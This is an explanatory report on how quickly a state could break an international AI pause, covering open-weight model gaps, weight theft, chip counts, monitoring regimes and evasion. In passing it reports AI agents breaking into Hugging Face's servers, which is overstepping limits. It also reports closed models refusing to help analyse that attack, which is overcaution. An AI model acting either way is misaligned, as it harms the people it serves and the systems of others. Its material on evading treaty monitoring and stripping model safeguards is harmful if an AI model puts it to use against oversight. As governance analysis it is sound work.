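The weight files are large but portable. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). They take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, which fits on one portable disk. The 4-bit version could download in 19 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

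Getting the model to run well takes longer. Engineers who already run large models might need a few days for a new open one, and a newcomer perhaps a few weeks, though these are guesses. A stolen closed model would be harder to run, because its developer wrote the software for its own clusters and sometimes its own chips. A thief who had only the weights would have to write matching software without documentation, which could add months.

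### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users can run such a model on their own machines, where the developer has little insight into what they do with it.

Epoch AI found that the best open model trailed the best closed one by an average of about three months on its capabilities index between January 2023 and October 2025. From January to May 2026, the average gap was four months, or 8 points.

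The four-month figure depends on a test that is generous to open models. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5 percent of repeated calculations on resampled benchmark results. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the gap grows to six months. The best score on the index rises by about 14 points a year, so the 8-point difference also suggests a gap of more than four months.

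Epoch AI says even this may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models. But *How far behind are open models* cautions that private tests often rely on outside companies to run the open models, and the gap will look too wide if those companies run them badly.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a narrower measure, how well models can attack computer systems. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it probably the most capable open model on cyber tasks at its release. In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long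 attack by itself, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. UK AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from few networks. In 2025, UK AISI measured a gap of six to ten months.

The gap in cyber ability between open and closed models may since have widened again. In April 2026, UK AISI measured some of its largest jumps ever, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, an open model, performed significantly below the newest closed models. On one simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the leading US models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

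Two more estimates are longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model, six to seven months behind on cyber ability. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind overall.

| Source | What it measures | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | Best available each day | 3 months |
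| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Digital Watch, citing CAISI | General ability, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

All these gaps are shorter than the 10 to 17 months that Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines took to beat the model that was best when they started. A state that only wants to match today's best model may therefore do better to wait for someone to publish an equally good one. This works only while other developers keep training and releasing models. If an agreement stopped them, the state would have only the models it had already downloaded.

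Other governments would struggle to find out which models a country had. Chinese open models are already widespread in the US economy, but much of their use is hard to track, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Foreign inspectors would have more trouble tracking models in a country that wanted to hide them.

### Weights from an ally or a company

A company can give a foreign government access to a model without giving it the weights. Microsoft does this when it serves OpenAI's models from its own data centres in the UAE. Similarly, American personnel guard the nuclear bombs that the United States keeps in Europe, though allied aircraft could carry them in a war. In both cases, the owner can withdraw what it has provided.

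A recipient that gets its own copy of a model, by contrast, can keep using it after the relationship ends. There is no public record of one government giving another a closed frontier model, but companies already install models on other organisations' machines. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. An ally with a suitable cluster could receive a model in the same way, and might need only weeks to get it working because the developer's engineers could help.

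The supplier's government could forbid this. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the US government has already placed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and lifted them after the company added safeguards. As a compromise, a supplier could install the model abroad but keep the weights inside one secure data centre that it monitors closely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this a promising way to monitor how a government uses a model. This arrangement would not help if the host government seized the site with the weights intact.

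Copies given to trusted recipients have also leaked. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them online. A year later, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Neither model was at the frontier, but a state can't assume that a model it shares with one ally will stay with that ally.

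### How well do developers protect their weights?

In 2024, researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker the defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a limited effort |
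| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL5 is meant to withstand attacks by organisations of 1,000 people or more, including hackers, spies and experts in tampering with hardware, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and guarantee that nobody could extract its weights. He thought the strictest rules would affect only small groups of staff, since most people at an AI company don't need direct access to a frontier model's full weights.

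RAND's scale sets targets but doesn't measure how secure any company is today. Developers publish some of their own standards, but outsiders can rarely test them. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They include limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At a thousandth of the 10-gigabit speed, copying 1.4 terabytes would take 13 days instead of 19 minutes, giving defenders more time to notice. But Anthropic did not claim these controls would stop a determined effort by a leading state, the attacker that matters most for breakout.

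There still seems to be no agreed standard for stopping such an attacker. In 2026, IFP recommended that US defence and intelligence agencies write consensus guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Since RAND published its levels, attackers have also gained AI models as a tool. Four closed models on public sale have completed the 32-step simulated attack. This shows that attacks are getting easier, but not that a model could steal weights from a leading AI company, because the simulated network, unlike such a company, had no active defenders.

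Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, Alper reports in the Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Companies have reported many more cases of distillation, which doesn't require the weights. In autumn 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their weights. He warned that China could wipe out the US lead with a single click.

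In the industry's best-known criminal case, a US jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its clusters. Those files would help someone build a cluster, but they don't include the weights of a finished model.

The small number of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim may not notice the theft, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. But a state planning a breakout can't count on stealing the model it wants by a particular date.

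### How many chips does it take to run a copy?

The weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and Nvidia's newer B300 has 288. The table shows the smallest number of chips that could hold Kimi K3.

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | H100s | B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 70 | 20 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 35 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 18 | 5 |

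The chips also need memory for the text that each user is working on, and Kimi K3 can take in up to a million tokens at a time. With 4-bit weights, four servers with 32 H100s in total would leave about 1.2 terabytes for this. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the servers would cost about $560,000 a year. Using fewer bits can make a model slightly less accurate, so a state with plenty of chips might choose the 8-bit version.

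The number of chips also limits how much work the model can do. Suppose Kimi K3 uses 100 billion weights for each token, which is a guess. Each token then takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. At 5 percent utilisation, the 32 H100s would write

$$\frac{32 \times 10^{15} \times 0.05}{2 \times 10^{11}} = 8{,}000$$

tokens a second, enough for 160 agents that each write 50 tokens a second. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s could run 50,000 agents and 100,000 could run half a million.

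The same 32 chips would need more than 1,200 years to complete the baseline training run. A copy of the weights therefore saves the most time for states with few chips. A state with 10,000 H100s avoids a four-year run, while one with a million saves only two weeks of chip time, though it also avoids months of preparation.

Restrictions that prevent training may do little to stop a state from using acquired weights. Scher and Thiergart describe placing chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The design is meant to make the chips useless for large training runs while still letting them run models efficiently. On the assumptions above, a group of 128 H100s could hold four copies of Kimi K3.

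A state willing to use an older or weaker model needs even less. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier models from at most a year earlier.

### What the holder can change

Whoever has a model's weights can train it further on their own documents, language or tasks, using far fewer chips than pre-training takes. The Shenzhen team that adapted DeepSeek-V4-Pro reportedly used about 1,000 Huawei chips. The House Homeland Security Committee lists customisation, along with low cost and near-frontier performance, among the reasons US companies adopt Chinese open models.

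The holder can also remove the safeguards, as Klyman and Piliero warned, and UK AISI says that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open models. This freedom also has legitimate uses. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, closed models refused to help analyse the attack because they misclassified the work as hacking. Hugging Face used open models instead, CBS News reports.

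But having the weights doesn't show that a state can train the next model. The weights reveal the architecture but not the training text, the order of the stages or the experiments that failed. The state also has no practice in keeping a large cluster running. The model could help with the programming, but the state would still need people who can decide what to train.

Continuing to train the acquired model avoids little of this work. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so a year-old frontier model was trained with about a fifth of the compute that a new one needs. Even if the holder could build on the old model without any loss, it would still have to supply the other four-fifths. K2 Think, which started from Alibaba's weights, remained behind the best closed models of its day. No developer is publicly known to have overtaken the frontier by starting from someone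 else's weights.

### Is it like stealing a warhead?

A stolen warhead is the closest nuclear counterpart to stolen weights, because the thief skips both enrichment and weaponization. Neither theft gives the thief the means to make more from scratch, such as an enrichment plant for warheads, or a training cluster and the people to run it for new models.

The main difference is that a warhead can explode only once, while a state can copy the weights as often as it likes, run as many copies as its chips allow, and give copies to others while keeping its own. A government that recovers a stolen warhead has removed the threat, but nobody could confirm that a thief had deleted every copy of a model.

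A country can also have nuclear warheads without being able to use them. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine also lacked some of the facilities needed to maintain the warheads, and it sent the last of them to Russia in 1996. Readable model weights have no launch code and need no maintenance. A thief with enough chips and working software can use them for years, although better models will eventually make them less valuable.

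A state that steals model weights catches up with the original developer for a few months at best, because the developer still has the model and is probably already improving it. This is a smaller advantage than a stolen warhead might bring, since the warhead could be something no rival in the region has. The stolen model could still be dangerous if it can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, where the harm doesn't depend on having the best model in the world.

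Other states would also have less time to react. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, for example by degrading its training runs or damaging its data centres. A baseline run on 100,000 H100s would give them almost five months to do so. A state with a stolen model has no training run to disrupt, and the 32 chips it needs for a first copy would be much harder to find than a cluster of 100,000. If the developer hasn't noticed the theft, other states could run out of time to respond before they learn of it.

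## How much longer is the real interval, and can an agreement rely on it?

An experienced developer with 100,000 installed H100s would probably need six to nine months to train a new frontier model, compared with just under five months in a calculation based on the chips alone. A newcomer with the same chips might need between a year and a half and almost five years. An agreement can't safely rely on that extra time, because the countries most able to break it already have experienced developers, and a newcomer could do much of the extra work in secret beforehand.

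### Adding up the critical path

The critical path runs through any unfinished preparation, the main run and post-training. Suppose the longest chain of unfinished preparation takes $P$ days and post-training takes $Q$. If methods improve by a factor of $g$ each year, the developer's methods are $y$ years old, and the cluster's availability is $a$, the total is

$$P + \frac{145 \times g^{y}}{a} + Q\ \text{days}.$$

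The table applies this to the baseline run with $g = 3$. Time is counted from the day the state diverts its chips to the forbidden run, so a year of secret preparation before that day is not included. All figures except availability are in months.

| Developer | Preparation left | Age of methods | Availability | Main run | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 0–1 | 0 | 95–80% | 5–6 | 1–2 | 6–9 |
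| Experienced, prepared for a year | 0 | 0 | 95–80% | 5–6 | 1–2 | 6–8 |
| Near-frontier | 3–6 | 4–6 | 90–80% | 8–10 | 1–3 | 12–19 |
| Near-frontier, prepared for a year | 0–1 | 0–4 | 90–80% | 5–9 | 1–2 | 6–12 |
| Newcomer | 5–18 | 6–12 | 80–44% | 10–33 | 2–6 | 17–57 |
| Newcomer, prepared for a year | 2–6 | 4–6 | 80–44% | 9–19 | 2–4 | 13–29 |

These totals are an illustration built from the evidence on each stage, not a published forecast. Meta calculated the availability figures for 100,000 chips, at 80 percent with its new restart method and 44 percent without it. The newcomer's preparation is 3 to 12 months of recruitment, then 2 to 6 months of trial runs on the full cluster. The other preparation times and all the post-training times are guesses. The near-frontier total is close to the 10 to 17 months that four companies took to beat the model that was best when they started, but this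 only weakly confirms the total because those cases influenced the guesses.

The high figures are the least certain. If methods improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, the unprepared near-frontier developer could need 24 months and the unprepared newcomer more than seven years. The highest totals describe a failing project, because a newcomer facing such a long run would stop to fix its recipe or its cluster.

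If the newcomer works in secret for a year before the chips are diverted, it needs 4 to 28 fewer months afterwards. During that year it can recruit, write software and test recipes on a small cluster, but it still has to learn to run 100,000 chips together. Including the secret year, the project takes 25 to 41 months, of which other countries might notice only the last 13 to 29. An experienced developer saves a month at most by working in secret first, because it has little left to prepare.

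The interval also depends on the number of chips. With a million H100s and the same availability, the experienced developer would need between six weeks and four months, and the unprepared newcomer 8 to 27 months, although a calculation based on the chips alone gives two weeks for both. With 10,000 chips, the training run would take years for any developer.

The table also assumes that the chips are already installed. If they were still in crates, construction would take between four months and two years, and even an experienced developer would need from ten months to almost three years in total. An agreement that kept spare chips in storage, away from any data centre that could hold them, would therefore delay experienced developers far more than a lack of know-how does.

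### Who could break a pause?

The United States and China have most of the developers that could break a pause quickly. A leading developer would already have the best model that existed when the pause began, so it would break out by training the next one. A developer slightly behind would first have to match that model, but it would also start with staff, code and data.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, they think the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates are consistent with the table, but Scher and colleagues don't separate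 the time needed for chips from the time needed for know-how.

Other countries can't use the whole interval to respond. Suppose inspectors take three months to notice a violation and governments take two more to agree on what to do. By then, an experienced developer that needs six months would be a month from finishing, while an unprepared newcomer that needs 17 months would still have a year to go.

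An agreement designed around the experienced developer's schedule would therefore work against both, but one designed around the newcomer's would fail against an experienced developer. Negotiators who don't know how much a country has prepared should use the prepared rows, just as they should allow for a country having designed a bomb before enriching uranium.

### Would the skills fade?

Frontier training has never stopped for several years, so nobody has observed how quickly developers would forget how to do it. MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea that a technology can be partly "uninvented" suggests that a long enough pause would slow a breakout, because experienced people would retire or change fields and new staff would have no large runs to learn from.

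Suppose a developer has 40 people with experience with large training runs. If 10 percent leave the field each year, 24 remain after five years, and if 20 percent leave, 13 remain. A team for a frontier run might need at least 20. But people who change jobs don't forget everything at once, and a government could ask them to come back or keep the team together on permitted work.

Model developers also have better records than the early weapons designers did. They keep the code, training logs and experimental results, as well as finished models, which new staff can use to understand the code. If five to ten people could retrain GPT-4, as Alex Paino guessed, a developer might still recover after losing most of its experienced staff.

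Permitted work would preserve some skills better than others. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, 1,000 H100s would take 29 days to reach that limit, so a developer could still practise month-long runs on a small cluster. A run on 100,000 H100s would reach the limit in seven hours, so engineers would get little practice at keeping that many chips synchronised for months. New generations of chips would also bring faults that nobody had seen in a long run.

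After several years, an experienced developer might therefore be more like a near-frontier one and need 12 to 19 months instead of six to nine. A year of secret practice could reverse most of that loss. Counting on any decay in the first few years would be imprudent.

### Gan's agreement clock

Growing stocks of chips could shorten a breakout faster than fading skills lengthen it. In Gan's model of a pause, computing power keeps growing, so the later a follower starts cheating, the less time it needs to catch the halted leader.

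| Months into the pause when cheating starts | Main example | Follower with the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.2 months |

In both columns, the follower starts six months behind. In the main example, it gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. In the last column, it has as much computing power as the leader, and all its progress comes from its own research.

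Gan's model assumes the 12 months. He took that figure and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and chose other values to fit them. He also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. The model then calculates how the 12 months would shrink under those assumptions. If the agreement stopped compute from growing, the follower's time to catch up wouldn't shrink.

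Gan then asks when both countries would willingly keep the agreement. Each gets a payoff of $C$ if both comply, $R$ if both race, and $T$ if it cheats without being caught in time. If monitoring produces an average of $m$ findings a month about a cheater, and other countries have $w$ months to respond, the cheater escapes detection with probability $e^{-mw}$. Compliance pays at least as well as cheating if

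$$C \ge (1 - e^{-mw})R + e^{-mw}T, \quad \text{or} \quad m \ge \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{T-R}{C-R}.$$

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. Gan sets $C$ at 2.5, $R$ at 1 and $T$ at 3.2. With a 12-month window, a 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter a country from cheating. This is a weak safety standard, since a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

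Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from cooperating. At Gan's assumed cost, the window has to be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months once the pause has lasted 18.9 months, and after that the agreement is no longer worth its cost. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement never works. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme, the limit falls from 18.9 months to 10.9.

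If hiring staff and learning to run a cluster added 2.4 months to every violation in the model, and inspectors could detect the violation throughout, cooperation would last until month 30.6 instead of month 18.9. A follower that had prepared during the pause would avoid this delay. The delay could therefore make an agreement last much longer, but only if it is hard to prepare in secret.

In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen frontier, but the leader restarts at month 36 and still reaches the final milestone first. The shrinking window matters most if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack.

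### Hidden chips and stockpiled chips

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario also from the AI Futures Project, describes the kind of agreement Gan has in mind. The United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They let AI advance at an agreed pace until the mid-2030s, then pause it at about the level of top human experts while researchers work on safety.

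The scenario's designers estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario (*Introducing Plan A*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026). According to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare.

If the world had computing power equal to 20 million H100s, even 1.5 percent of it would equal 300,000 H100s, enough to finish the baseline run in 48 days if a state could gather them on one network. Such a stock might build up through smuggling. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, found listings on three Chinese online marketplaces that implied about 100,000 smuggled H100s by December 2024, though it calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Those chips were spread among many sellers rather than gathered in a cluster.

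The AI Futures Project nevertheless calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, Astral Codex Ten reports. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve their successors so fast that their abilities rise far beyond human level. That is much harder to reach than the end of the baseline run, so the estimate is compatible with 48 days for that run. An agreement that aimed to stop anyone from training another model like Grok 4 could not rely on that decade.

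Plan A's estimate also depends on keeping better methods away from covert projects. Methods spread more easily than chips, so the plan tries to get most of its progress from adding chips. Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the resulting stockpile of chips would make any breakdown of the agreement far more dangerous. Total computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

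Methods can build up too. Under Plan A, companies publish new methods, and the participating countries decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned methods at once.

Whether know-how would still slow such a country depends on whether people or AI systems do the work. On ten million H100s, the baseline run would take a day and a half, but preparation and post-training would still take an experienced developer one to three months if people did them at today's pace. Davidson's shortest times assume that AI systems do the research, which is plausible in Plan A's later years, when countries have millions of AI systems at the level of top experts.

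Plan A relies on a threat to prevent this. Each country puts nearly all its data centres where the other could destroy them, and its chips work only while the other keeps sending encrypted permission. Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation and destroy the data centres within days. He doubts even more that they would choose to. The plan also calls for destroying the violator's chip factories and robots, and the violator would probably respond in kind, so a country might prefer to join the race.

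His alternative is to freeze the stock of chips and let AI improve slowly through better methods. The countries could add chips later if that turned out to be safer, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. But he accepts that better methods would be more likely to leak to covert projects, and isn't sure which approach is safer overall. For an agreement that relies on breakout time, the freeze has a clear advantage at first, because the chips available for a violation don't grow in number. The freeze would lose this advantage if methods improved and leaked quickly enough.

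### Counting chips and nothing else

Chip monitoring is relatively cheap. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial equipment for Plan A's version would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Inspectors would look for physical objects and wouldn't need to judge anyone's research.

The draft treaty also shows how strict such a regime might have to be. It bans anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

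Counting chips becomes less effective as better methods reduce the number a violator needs. If methods improve threefold a year for five years, a run that once took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 2 × 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could then finish it in two months. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They also note that progress can come in jumps, which would give inspectors little warning, and that some future approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

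Governments could make the breakout time much longer by removing chips instead of monitoring them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled both existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose not to propose this because people could then no longer use today's AI models safely and cheaply. They instead accept a shorter breakout time and rely on inspections and enforcement.

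### Restricting research as well

The draft treaty therefore also limits research that would make general AI models more capable or undermine inspections. It leaves room for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and inspectors check that they use only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method in one of these runs would be a sign that someone had been doing banned research.

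These limits would slow the yearly fall in the compute that a violator needs and keep newcomers from learning new methods without developing them. But they would do little to delay an experienced developer in the first years, since its staff already know the current methods and the best public recipes can't be withdrawn. The treaty's limit also isn't far below the compute already used to train capable models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit.

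Restricting research has much greater drawbacks than counting chips. Scher and colleagues concede that it is normally a bad idea, and that the limits might have to cover a broad range of AI research. Society would lose useful discoveries, and officials would have to decide which ideas were too dangerous to study. A government could abuse that power to stop research it disliked for other reasons. Governments could also disagree about where safety research ends and capability research begins, since the same experiment can serve both.

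Plan A makes research public partly so that each country can see what the others are doing. If an agreement banned publication instead, covert projects would have less to copy, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a country's research stayed within the agreement's limits. As a compromise, countries could show sensitive research to foreign inspectors without publishing it, though the inspectors' governments would then learn the methods.

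### Watching the people

Staff are the third thing an agreement could monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. They suggest that governments interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies, while keeping the methods as unintrusive as possible. It would make sense to start with the much smaller group, perhaps a few hundred people, who have led part of a large training run.

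Unlike counting chips, tracking experienced AI staff could reveal preparation before a state diverts any chips. A secret project has to recruit such people, and inspectors might notice if 30 of them changed jobs at once, or stopped publishing and attending interviews.

Whistleblowers become more useful as the project grows. Suppose each of a secret team's 150 members independently has a 1 percent chance per year of revealing it. The chance that at least one does so within a year is then 78 percent. If each has only a 0.1 percent chance, for example because the state threatens their families, it falls to 14 percent. Gan's 32 percent would require about a 0.26 percent chance per member over the 12-month window. These individual probabilities are made up, and people in a closely guarded project might influence one another, but the calculation shows that informants could help deter a violation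 even if each is unlikely to come forward.

The approach is probably least effective in the countries where it is most needed. An authoritarian government can choose loyal staff, prepare them for interviews and punish anyone who talks. Interviews would also expose trade secrets, and innocent researchers might have to account for their work and travel for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse the tracking of researchers, but think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would carry a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

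AI agents could also make staff a less reliable source of warning. If agents cut the secret team from 150 people to 30, and each person remained as likely to leak, the chance of a leak within a year would fall from 78 to 26 percent. A smaller team would also need to hire fewer experts from abroad. Interviews and whistleblower programmes would then be most useful early in a pause, before a state could replace most of the people who might talk.
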